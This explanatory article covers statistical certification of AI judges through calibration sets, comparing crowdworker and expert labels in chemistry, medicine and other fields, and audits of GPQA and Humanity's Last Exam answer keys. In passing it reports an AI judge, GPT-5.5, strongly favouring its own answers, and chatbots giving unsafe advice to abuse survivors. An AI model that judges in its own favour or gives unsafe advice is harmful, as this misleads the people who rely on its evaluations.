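# Expert-Only Calibration Sets for Certifying AI Judges on Specialist Tasks

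## What does it mean to certify an AI judge, and what does the calibration set do?

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. When human graders would be too slow or expensive, developers use AI judges to rank models on leaderboards, mark benchmark answers, and supply the preferences that other models learn from. AI judges make mistakes, often with high confidence, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how often it agrees with people.

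An AI judge is usually checked by comparing its labels with human labels on a sample. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, a judge labels each agent response as an abstention or not. Three people also labelled 200 of the responses, and the judge differed from their majority on 4. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how much lower the agreement rate could be on responses that nobody labelled. A certificate addresses this by setting a floor under the judge's rate of agreement with human labels, with a stated limit on the chance that the floor is wrong.

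Suppose a laboratory wants an AI judge to pick the better answer in each of thousands of pairs of answers to organic chemistry questions. One question asks for the main product when hydrogen bromide adds to 1-methylcyclohexene in the presence of peroxides. The first answer is a fluent page on Markovnikov's rule, the textbook rule for such additions, and wrongly gives 1-bromo-1-methylcyclohexane. The second is two lines long. It explains that peroxides reverse the rule and correctly gives 1-bromo-2-methylcyclohexane.

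To find out when it can trust such picks, the laboratory asks people to pick from a few hundred pairs too. These human-labelled pairs are the calibration set. The labellers could be domain experts, here chemists with advanced training or professional practice in the field. They could also be crowdworkers, who are paid to label and need no training in chemistry. The statistics and the form of the certificate are the same either way, but what the certificate means depends on who did the labelling.

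### From a confidence score to a threshold

Most later work builds on the method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. The method uses selective evaluation, in which the judge decides only the items on which its confidence passes a threshold, and the rest go to a stronger judge or a person. The share of items the judge decides is its coverage.

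The procedure first requires a confidence score c(x), a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies the judge's verdict on item x. Jung and colleagues found that two obvious candidates, the probability the model assigns to its own verdict and the confidence it states when asked, were both badly inflated. With GPT-4-turbo as judge on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the average gap between confidence and agreement with people was about 0.22 for either score. Their replacement, Simulated Annotators, shows the model a few labelled examples from one human annotator and has it predict that person's verdict on the new item. It repeats this for several annotators (five in the main experiments) and averages the predicted probabilities, so confidence drops when the simulated annotators disagree. This method reduced the gap to 0.095.

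The certificate can hold even if the score is inaccurate. But a poor score reduces coverage, because good and bad verdicts are mixed at every level of confidence and few thresholds pass the test that follows.

The laboratory now chooses two numbers, α and δ. α is the largest share of disagreements with the human labels that it will tolerate among the decided items, and δ is the chance it will accept of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. For any candidate threshold λ, it counts the number n of calibration items with c(x) ≥ λ and the number k of those items on which the judge and the human label disagree.

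The ratio k/n estimates the judge's true disagreement rate at that threshold, but a lucky calibration set can make the estimate too low. So the method works with an upper bound:

R⁺(λ) = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n independent items when each has probability R of producing one. The bound is the largest true rate R at which k or fewer disagreements would still occur with probability at least δ. It is exact, meaning that it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a bell-curve approximation, so it remains valid when n is small. It is called the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper.

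With invented figures for the chemistry case, 500 calibration items and α = δ = 0.10, the calculation could run like this:

| Threshold λ | Items decided (n) | Disagreements (k) | Observed rate | Upper bound R⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 380 | 34 | 8.9% | 11.1% |

The laboratory reads down the table from the strictest threshold and stops at the first bound above 10%. That happens at 0.70, even though the observed rate there is still below 10%. The laboratory therefore sets the threshold at 0.80 and can expect the judge to decide about 60% of future items.

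Each bound has a chance of up to δ of falling below the true rate. If a laboratory computes the bound for a hundred thresholds and then picks the passing one with the most coverage, the chance that the chosen bound is too low can exceed δ. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds, but that makes every test very demanding. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed sequence testing, a technique from clinical trial statistics. The analyst fixes the order of the tests before looking at the labels, runs each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure.

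This is enough because the procedure can end on a threshold whose true disagreement rate exceeds α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. Otherwise, testing stops there or earlier. A single test at level δ lets such a threshold through with probability at most δ.

The argument holds even if disagreement does not fall steadily as confidence rises. In that case, the sequence may fail early and stop with little coverage, but it is no more likely to end on a bad threshold. The sequence does have to begin at a threshold that enough calibration items pass, because a threshold that admits only 21 items has a bound of 10.4% even with no disagreement.

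### What the two probabilities range over

Write f(x) for the judge's verdict, y for the human label and λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure selects. The theorem of Jung and colleagues is that

P( f(x) = y | c(x) ≥ λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability in the formula is the chance that the judge's verdict on a new item matches the label a human would have given, provided that the item comes from the same source as the calibration set and the judge decides it. In the chemistry example, this probability is at least 90%. It is an average over all decided items, so a verdict on a hard stereochemistry problem may be much less likely to match, with easy questions making up the difference. The formula implies nothing about items the judge declines to decide.

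The outer probability, 1 − δ, is taken over possible calibration sets. If many laboratories each collected their own 500 labelled items and ran the procedure, at least 90% of them would get a threshold that meets the limit. The rest would hold certificates that look the same but are wrong. A laboratory cannot tell from its own calibration set which group it is in. It can choose a smaller δ, but that lowers coverage.

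The method also extends to a chain of judges, which starts with a cheap model. Each judge can pass the items it is uncertain about to a stronger one. Each has its own threshold, calibrated only on the items that the earlier judges passed on. With three judges, each test runs at δ/3, so the total chance of failure is at most δ and the certificate covers the whole chain.

### What the experiments found

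Jung and colleagues ran a chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on two main datasets. TL;DR contains pairs of short summaries of online posts, with several human labels for each pair. Chatbot Arena contains pairs of chatbot answers to questions from real users, with one human label for each pair. For each dataset, they drew 500 calibration items at random, set δ to 0.1, tested the resulting thresholds on other items, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. Their "guarantee success rate" is the share of splits in which agreement on the test items reached the target.

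| Method | TL;DR, 90% target: coverage | success | Chatbot Arena, 85% target: coverage | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by observed rate only | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The variant in the third row uses the calibration labels but leaves out the upper bound. It takes the loosest threshold at which the observed rate of disagreement stays under α. It succeeds about half the time, because the observed rate falls below the true rate about as often as above it. On TL;DR, adding the bound lowers coverage by 2 points and nearly doubles the success rate. The success rates with the bound, 90.8% and 91.0%, are close to the 90% target set by δ = 0.1.

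The models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which model does the judging. A better judge with a better confidence score would have higher coverage at the same target. The gap between the target and the judge's ability carries over less easily to newer models. GPT-4 agreed with the Chatbot Arena labels on about 78% of items when it judged every item, so it could reach an 85% target only by declining some.

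To test whether the judges abstain on the right items, Jung and colleagues collected fresh labels for 600 Chatbot Arena items, with three to five people labeling each, and measured the share who backed the majority verdict. That share averaged 0.902 on items the judges had decided and 0.815 on items where they had abstained. This difference was statistically significant. The two groups of items did not differ significantly in the relative length of the two answers or in how much their wording overlapped. The shares measure agreement among the annotators, not how often the judges matched them. Their range is also compressed, because with three annotators and two options the majority share cannot fall below two thirds. Within those limits, the result supports the idea that the judges tend to have low confidence on items where ordinary people disagree.

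This kind of confidence could mislead on a chemistry question. People who lack the relevant knowledge may all prefer the fluent page on Markovnikov's rule, and a judge that simulates them would then be confident in that preference.

### Whose labels, and labels of what

"Human" in these experiments meant ordinary annotators and users. The 600-item study recruited 21 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, at 15 dollars an hour. They had a bachelor's degree in any subject, spoke fluent English, had a record of approved work and had passed a test of ten qualifying examples. They were instructed to look up unfamiliar material and could occasionally skip an item. By the definition used here, they were crowdworkers, and careful ones. When the task is comparing everyday chatbot answers, their verdicts are arguably what an AI judge should predict.

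An example from the appendix of *Trust or Escalate* shows the difference between agreement and correctness. A user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One answer is "A great electrical engineer", and the other is a full paragraph that refers to Tesla as "she" throughout and wrongly credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. The annotators unanimously preferred the paragraph, and so did Mistral-7B, so this counts as a success under the certificate. That may be right if the question is which reply a user would rather have, since the short one is hardly an answer. But if the goal were to certify that a judge picks the more accurate text, the same choice would count as an error.

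The theorem holds regardless of who or what supplies the labels. The proof uses the label y only to check whether it matches the judge's verdict, so the binomial arithmetic is the same whether y comes from a passing user, a majority of five crowdworkers, a chemistry professor or a coin toss (although with coin tosses no threshold would pass). A later method in the same family, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), warns that its guarantees are not "absolute correctness certificates". If the chemistry laboratory uses a calibration set labelled by crowdworkers, it gets a valid certificate of agreement with crowdworkers. To make a claim about chemistry, it needs a further premise about how often crowdworkers are right, and errors in the labels limit how strong that claim can be.

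The calibration items must come from the same source as the items the judge will decide later, because the upper bound treats each decided calibration item as an independent draw with probability R of a disagreement, and the certificate then applies this R to future items. If the calibration set consists of general chatbot questions and the judge later grades organic chemistry, each task has its own R, and a bound on the first does not bound the second. Adding more chatbot labels would only make the estimate of the chatbot rate more precise.

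Adding some chemistry questions to the calibration set is not enough either. Suppose that a tenth of the decided items are chemistry questions, on which the judge agrees with the labels 60% of the time, and that it agrees on 95% of the rest. Overall agreement is then 91.5%. A certificate of at least 90% agreement would be true for the mixture but would badly mislead chemists. Certifying a judge for a specialist task therefore requires calibration items from that task, and a small, separate calibration set for each field is more useful for this than a large common one.

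Jung and colleagues tested one departure from the rule. They split Chatbot Arena so that no model whose answers appeared in the calibration set also appeared in the test set. This imitates the common case where a judge calibrated on existing models has to grade a new one. At the 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91.0% of splits, though coverage fell to 55.4%. At a 90% target, it succeeded in 90.7% of splits and covered 31.8% of items. These results are reassuring about new models, but they are empirical and the theorem does not cover this case. The shift was also mild, because the questions and labellers came from the same pool in both sets. Moving from general chat to graduate chemistry changes the questions and, if experts take over the labelling, the labels too.

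### The methods of 2026

Later work has kept the basic design and changed individual parts of it. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both the confidence score and the type of guarantee. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so SCOPE queries the judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. If the judge picks a different answer when the order is reversed, the average falls near one half, which counts as high uncertainty. This score requires only the two queries and no sample annotators.

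SCOPE replaces the binomial bound with a simple budget: a threshold is admissible if the decided calibration items include at most αn − 1 disagreements. In the invented table above, the row that failed would now pass, since its 34 disagreements are below the budget of 37, and coverage would rise from 60% to 76%. But the laboratory gives up δ, because SCOPE's stated guarantee is for the error rate averaged over all possible calibration sets. In the experiments of Badshah and colleagues, with α at 0.10, average error was between 0.097 and 0.099 for every judge on all three main benchmarks. Since these averages are so close to the limit, some spread around them implies that a fair share of individual calibration sets produce thresholds with error rates above it. A laboratory that will collect only one expensive set of expert labels therefore has good reason to prefer the older form of guarantee.

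Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, show that a judge's agreement with people does not always rise with its confidence score. They train a small neural network to rank the items on which the judge matches the human label above those on which it does not. The training takes about 3,000 additional examples per dataset. Such examples are plentiful for everyday preferences, but in a specialist field, labelling them would cost several times as much as labelling the calibration set.

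Their re-run of the original method is the most troubling evidence about it so far. It used newer open models as judges, 500 calibration items, an 85% target and δ = 0.1, which means the chain should meet the target in at least 90% of splits. With Simulated Annotators, the chain succeeded in 90.8% of splits on AlpacaEval and 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, but in 73.6% on TL;DR and only 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The learned score raised the last two figures to 79.2% and 51.6%, still well below 90%. A second chain, with Mistral-7B as its first judge, fell short of 90% on all four datasets with either score.

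Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to disorder in the confidence scores. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because under fixed sequence testing such disorder should lower coverage, not cause more failures. Part of the shortfall may arise because the success rate depends on agreement measured on a finite set of test items, which can fall below the target by chance even when the true rate is above it. The code may also differ from the procedure described in the paper. Until the cause is known, users of the method would do well to keep some labelled items out of the calibration and check the threshold on them.

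Of the new methods, the one in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) is closest to grading specialist answers. Its judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is correct, rather than comparing two answers. If its confidence is below a threshold, it searches the web, reads the top three results and tries again under a second threshold. It abstains only if it is still unsure. In one case, with Qwen3-8B both answering and judging on the Natural Questions benchmark and α at 0.20, coverage rose from 7% to 82%.

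Badshah and colleagues prove the guarantee for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but their main procedure searches over many pairs and keeps the one with the most coverage. Only a more conservative variant, which uses a Bonferroni correction, accounts for that search. In the experiments, the observed error rate still stayed at or below α throughout.

The other qualification is that no person graded the answers for these experiments. Each label came from comparing an answer with the benchmark's reference answer, and for the main results a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, made that comparison. The main error rates therefore measure how often the judge disagreed with another model that had the reference answers. That is a reasonable stand-in for the truth on trivia questions with short, settled answers, but a question about a reaction mechanism first needs a reference answer written by someone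 who knows the chemistry.

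## What goes wrong when crowdworkers label specialist tasks?

Some of the mistakes that crowdworkers make on chemistry questions are random, such as misreading the name of a compound or clicking the wrong button. Labellers seldom make these mistakes on the same item, so a majority vote over several labellers removes most of them. But if most people who don't know chemistry prefer the same wrong answer for the same reason, a majority vote makes that answer the label.

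### More labels, same mistake

Suppose that 70% of crowdworkers would pick the correct answer on an ordinary item in the chemistry set. On a trap item, such as the pair in which the fluent page on Markovnikov's rule is wrong, only 30% would. These figures are invented. If the labellers choose independently, the chance that their majority picks the wrong answer is:

| Labellers per item | Ordinary item | Trap item |
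|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 21 | 3% | 97% |

Now suppose traps make up a fifth of the items that the judge decides. The judge picks the correct answer on 97% of the ordinary items but the fluent wrong one on 90% of the traps, so it is correct on about 80% of items overall. With one label per item, it agrees with the crowdworkers on only 68% of items, because random errors in the labels create disagreement even where the judge is right. With 21 labels per item, it agrees with the majority on 93%, although its accuracy is still about 80%. The extra labels mostly cancel out the random errors on ordinary items, but on traps they make the majority choose the fluent wrong answer about as reliably as the judge does.

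Labelling more items only makes the estimate of the judge's agreement with crowdworkers more precise. In the earlier table, 21 disagreements in 300 decided items gave an upper bound of 9.3% on the disagreement rate. With 210 disagreements in 3,000 items, the bound would be about 7.6%. The laboratory could then certify 92% agreement with crowdworkers for a judge that gets a fifth of the chemistry items wrong. Chemists who labelled every item correctly would have agreed with the judge on 80% of them, and the judge would have failed a 90% target.

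A stricter confidence threshold might not screen out the traps either, because a judge that simulates crowdworkers could be as confident on them as on ordinary items.

### Judging what one cannot check

How often real labellers fall into such traps depends on what they rely on when they cannot check an answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old model, answer 150 patient questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated each answer for accuracy. They classed 44% of the answers as low-accuracy, meaning that most of the ratings for each were "maybe" or worse. Then 96 laypeople each read ten answers from a mix of doctors' and AI answers, without knowing which were which, and judged whether each was valid. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81%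 of the doctors' answers.

These verdicts are nearly useless as labels of correctness. If the same rates held for all 150 AI answers, 42% of the answers that laypeople accepted would be low-accuracy, compared with 44% of all 150.

The laypeople also reported understanding the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, whether or not the AI answers were accurate. The groups of answers did not differ significantly in word count or on a standard readability formula, so length is unlikely to explain the result. Fluency might explain it, but Shekar and colleagues did not vary fluency independently.

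Their physicians also shared some errors. Three who knew which answers came from a model rated those answers well below the doctors' answers, while six others who did not know the source saw no significant difference. The accuracy classes came from physicians who knew the source, so some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been better than their label. Experts who label a calibration set should therefore not see where an answer came from.

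Length can even count against an answer. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) assesses LLM advice for people whose partners use phones, accounts or trackers to spy on or harass them. Survivors complained 71 times that the advice was overwhelming, and 41 of those complaints were about Ruth, a chatbot built to give such advice, which began its answers with a long standard preamble. Survivors also rated themselves least confident about following Ruth's advice.

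The same study shows how hard it is for a layperson to spot errors in plausible advice. In 21 answers, chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to people dealing with spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment. A VPN is sensible in other settings, but it does nothing about spyware already on the phone. To catch such errors, two researchers with experience in the field consulted about three authoritative sources per question. They found 86% of 268 answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

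When 114 survivors rated answers from the same four chatbots, their ratings did not differ significantly between answers the researchers considered perfect and the rest. With only 22 perfect answers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But Aimee, the chatbot with the highest share of unsafe answers (74%), also received the highest average confidence rating. The survivors were not rating safety, and anyone who used their ratings to choose the safest chatbot would have chosen the least safe one.

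Skilled non-experts who could look things up scored 34% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which suggests that looking things up does not always make up for a lack of expertise. Experts do not always look things up either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tested a system that answers scholarly questions, and only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. Others came across wrong citations by accident. Some also worried that believable errors would mislead readers, especially the general public. Labelling instructions therefore have to require checking, even when the labellers have the expertise to do it.

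### An AI judge with lay preferences

If an AI judge tends to prefer what laypeople prefer, lay labels will make it look better than it is. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found this pattern with GPT-4, which is now several generations old, in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared the pairs of answers in their own field, picked the better one in each pair and explained their choices. GPT-4 did the same, once with a general prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert. Ten lay users per field, recruited through Prolific, also compared the pairs.

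| Agreement on which answer is better overall | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge and lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, and lay users | 76% | 76% |

A laboratory that relied on the lay labels would have measured 80% agreement with the judge, while the experts' labels gave 64% for dietitians and 60% for psychologists. The judge differed from lay users on 20% of comparisons and from dietitians on 36%, so lay users and dietitians must have differed from each other on at least 16%. For lay users and psychologists, the minimum is 20%.

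The experts' explanations suggest what GPT-4 missed as a judge. Dietitians rejected answers with false or outdated claims, for example about carbohydrates or a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often repeated details from the answers and left out such dangers. GPT-4 also tended to equate clarity with detail, whereas the experts wanted short, plain answers that would not overwhelm a client. The experts and GPT-4 agreed more on tone and on referring people to a professional.

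Szymanski and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because developers tune models on preferences between answers that they collect mostly from laypeople. They did not test this. If they are right, a laboratory that certifies such a judge with crowdworkers' labels is checking the model against the kind of people whose preferences shaped it, so the laboratory should expect high agreement whether or not the judge can assess dietetics answers correctly.

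The study is too small to measure the effect precisely. All of the judge's agreement rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count over 25 items. If so, the gap between lay users and experts is four items in dietetics and five in mental health. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference is significant at p < 0.0001, which is hard to reach with so few items unless the test treated ten people's verdicts on the same pair as independent. The results for narrower questions rest on even less data. For example, the judge's rates of agreement on accuracy, 56% with dietitians and 80% with psychologists, each come from only about ten questions.

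### Comparisons since 2024

Later work shows that lay labels can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The supporters were people, so the study tests labelling rather than AI answers. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models answered the same 21 questions from four rating schemes. One question, for example, was whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions.

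Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts' median rating and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but the values the paper lists have a median of 0.33), and 0.30 between the crowdworkers and Gemini. A laboratory that calibrated Gemini on the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that it was a poor judge and either rejected it or made it abstain on items it could have judged well.

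The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one judge agreed more with laypeople and the other with experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a newer model, its prompt included worked examples, and it answered specific questions instead of picking the better answer overall. It is unclear which of these differences mattered. A laboratory with only lay labels cannot tell whether they overstate or understate its judge's accuracy.

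The crowdworkers in this study shared much of their error. On 18 of the 21 questions, their average ratings were higher than the experts'. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for good intentions. In one dataset, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive. No two experts disagreed in this way. Averaging the crowdworkers' ratings did not bring them up to the level of agreement between experts, though the dataset on which this is easiest to check had a median of only three crowdworkers per conversation.

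AI judges also make errors that averaging cannot remove. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared current models' verdicts with those of specialist physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which AI model gave the best answers, but not on how to rank the others. GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, had an average rank correlation with the physicians of −0.2, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Combining several models into a jury raised the average only to −0.07. In medicine, newer AI judges therefore still need to be checked against expert labels, which other models' votes cannot replace.

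Lay labels can also fail because laypeople miss differences between answers that experts see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same 90 answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well. However, they rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easy the advice was to act on, not accuracy or harm, so the study did not directly test lay accuracy.

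*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025) found a similar contrast outside medicine. Experts favoured one of two AI-written versions of survey questions, while participants recruited through Prolific had mixed preferences. If laypeople split evenly on an item, their majority vote is random, so collecting more lay labels would not recover the experts' preference.

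Few of these studies asked lay people and experts the same question about the same AI output, so there is little evidence on how often their labels differ. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models against expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine, but deliberately left out crowdworkers because they might not be able to do the work satisfactorily. That assumption is reasonable, but we still don't know whether lay labels in contract law, for example, would be wrong on 5% of items or 40%.

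### When crowdworkers are the right people to ask

Crowdworkers are better labellers than experts when the certificate should describe what laypeople prefer. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had asked for support had also rated the replies. Crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did on six of nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people who asked for support may both simply have been generous. Still, a person can judge better than an expert whether a reply made them feel understood.

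The same applies to whether an answer is easy to follow. The psychologists and dietitians who preferred short answers were predicting how clients would react, and a laboratory could ask the clients directly. Afolabi and colleagues found that laypeople tended to have more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete. A laboratory could certify that a judge calibrated on lay labels picks the answer lay readers find clearer at least 90% of the time. That certificate would be useful to a patient information service, provided nobody reads it as a claim about safety.

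The laypeople also need relevant experience. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* argues that only survivors can say whether they could act on a piece of advice. The researchers screened 1,133 people on Prolific to find 141 survivors. Even survivors' ratings of the same answer agreed poorly, probably because their circumstances differed. A certificate based on one survivor's label per item would therefore be weak evidence of whether another survivor could act on the same advice.

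Lay preferences can also conflict with each other. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from language models above those from therapists on every dimension, yet still strongly preferred to seek help from a human therapist. A certificate built on their ratings would cover which text they preferred, not which source of help they would choose. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation questions for people who use AI judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask for the intended audience of an evaluation and criticise the common practice of not reporting who the annotators were. Readers need both facts to tell whose preference a certificate describes.

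Crowdworkers can also label specialist items by comparing answers with an expert's reference answer. If the reference is "1-bromo-2-methylcyclohexane", anyone can see that an answer with the same name matches. The certificate then shows that the judge agrees with people who compared answers with the reference. It supports a claim about correctness only if the reference is right and the comparison needs no chemistry, but the comparison often does. For example, "2-bromo-1-methylcyclohexane" is a non-standard name for the same compound, and a careful crowdworker would mark it wrong. A crowdworker may also pass an answer that gives the right product with a nonsensical mechanism.

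A checklist works in the same way, and the advice on technology-facilitated abuse shows which items suit a layperson. The researchers noted 80 times that an answer should have warned that changing passwords or devices might provoke the abuser. Once an expert has put that warning on the list, a crowdworker can check whether an answer includes it. An item asking whether a VPN is bad advice would not suit a layperson, because judging it takes expertise in how the abuser's actions and methods affect the answer. The lay groups in the comparisons above had neither a reference answer nor an expert's checklist, so those comparisons may overstate the errors that crowdworkers would make with one.

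Training is the remaining option, and the evidence on it is mixed. In one of the four datasets, the crowdworkers had an hour of training before they labelled conversations. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this did not close the gap with experts. On whether a reply explored the other person's experiences, the trained workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51, while pairs of experts reached 0.74 to 0.84. But on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, the trained workers reached 0.70 and pairs of experts only 0.35 to 0.56. The comparison slightly favours the workers, because they were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's rating. Even so, an hour of training seems to have been enough for the question about warmth or concern, but not for the one about exploring experiences.

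A certificate based on such labels certifies agreement with people who have had that particular training. To present it as agreement with experts, a laboratory would need experts to label some of the same items, including ones on which the trained workers all agreed, because an error they all share would not show up as disagreement.

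## How often do domain experts disagree with one another on specialist tasks?

Chemists who label the calibration set should be misled by the page on Markovnikov's rule far less often than crowdworkers, but they will still disagree with one another on some items. Published figures for disagreement among experts range from about 13% to more than 70%. Much of that range comes from different definitions of disagreement, so a laboratory can't assume that one of these figures is the error rate of its own experts' labels.

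### GPQA and the 74% figure

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written by domain experts in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts gave each question four options and marked one as correct. A second expert in the same field then tried to answer it, and the writer could revise it once before a third expert tried it. Skilled people from outside the field, three per question, also tried with free use of the web and scored 34%.

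In the full, unfiltered GPQA collection, the experts chose the marked answer 65% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-experts scored 34%, only 9 points better than guessing, although they spent over 30 minutes on each question on average.

So an expert differed from the question's writer 35% of the time. Some of these differences were slips. GPQA's creators read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the cases where an expert had differed from the writer, the expert admitted a mistake or described how they had made it. If those cases count as agreement, the rate becomes

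0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74

The remaining 26% is a rough upper estimate of the share of faulty questions. It is probably too high, because some experts will have made mistakes without admitting them, and two people in the same subfield can know different things. The 74% figure discounts only the mistakes that experts admitted, so any flawed questions are still among the 26%. Zollicoffer and colleagues also report 74%, but they incorrectly describe it as the experts' accuracy after discounting flawed questions.

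Developers often test models on GPQA's Diamond subset, which has 198 questions. GPQA includes a question in this subset only if both experts chose the answer marked correct, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong.

This filter doesn't guarantee that every Diamond question is sound, because an expert can choose the marked answer for the wrong reason. One of GPQA's creators therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. He guesses that few experts matched a wrong answer this way, but nobody has measured how many did.

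Suppose, as an invented example, that 26% of the full collection has a wrong answer marked as correct, that the two experts work independently, and that each chooses the marked answer 65% of the time overall. If experts match a wrong answer only by luck, a quarter of the time, about 3% of the questions that pass both experts are faulty. But if experts share the writer's misconception half of the time, about 15% are faulty. Requiring non-experts to fail would raise both figures somewhat, because non-experts are less likely to choose the marked answer when it is wrong.

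One of GPQA's physics questions has a milder fault. The question concerns Kraus operators, which describe how a process such as noise changes a quantum state, but it attributes them to the state itself and also gets a formula wrong. The first expert still agreed with the marked answer. The second pointed out the wording, but only after the single round of revision was over. Another physicist later worked out that the marked answer was still the right choice among the four. Experts can agree on the answer to a faulty question, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the questions are well made.

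### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, and nobody had to check the answers in full. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, with a $500,000 prize pool to attract them. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the process in a *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

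Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to find questions that leading models got wrong. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then gave feedback on each question, and organisers and reviewers approved the best. Because the questions were specialised, the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every worked solution. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

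Screening for questions that models fail also selects for wrong answer keys, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key is marked as failing. If a hypothetical 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and the models "failed" all of these, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review, or 27%. Even careful contributors could therefore have left the reviewers with many bad keys to catch.

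FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It then used the agent and independent experts to audit the text-only chemistry and biology questions, and reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers to the 321 questions and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that models had to fail a question for it to be included.

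HLE's organisers responded by reviewing a subset of the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could reply. They found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When the organisers instead counted every question to which even one expert objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence for the answer that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper.

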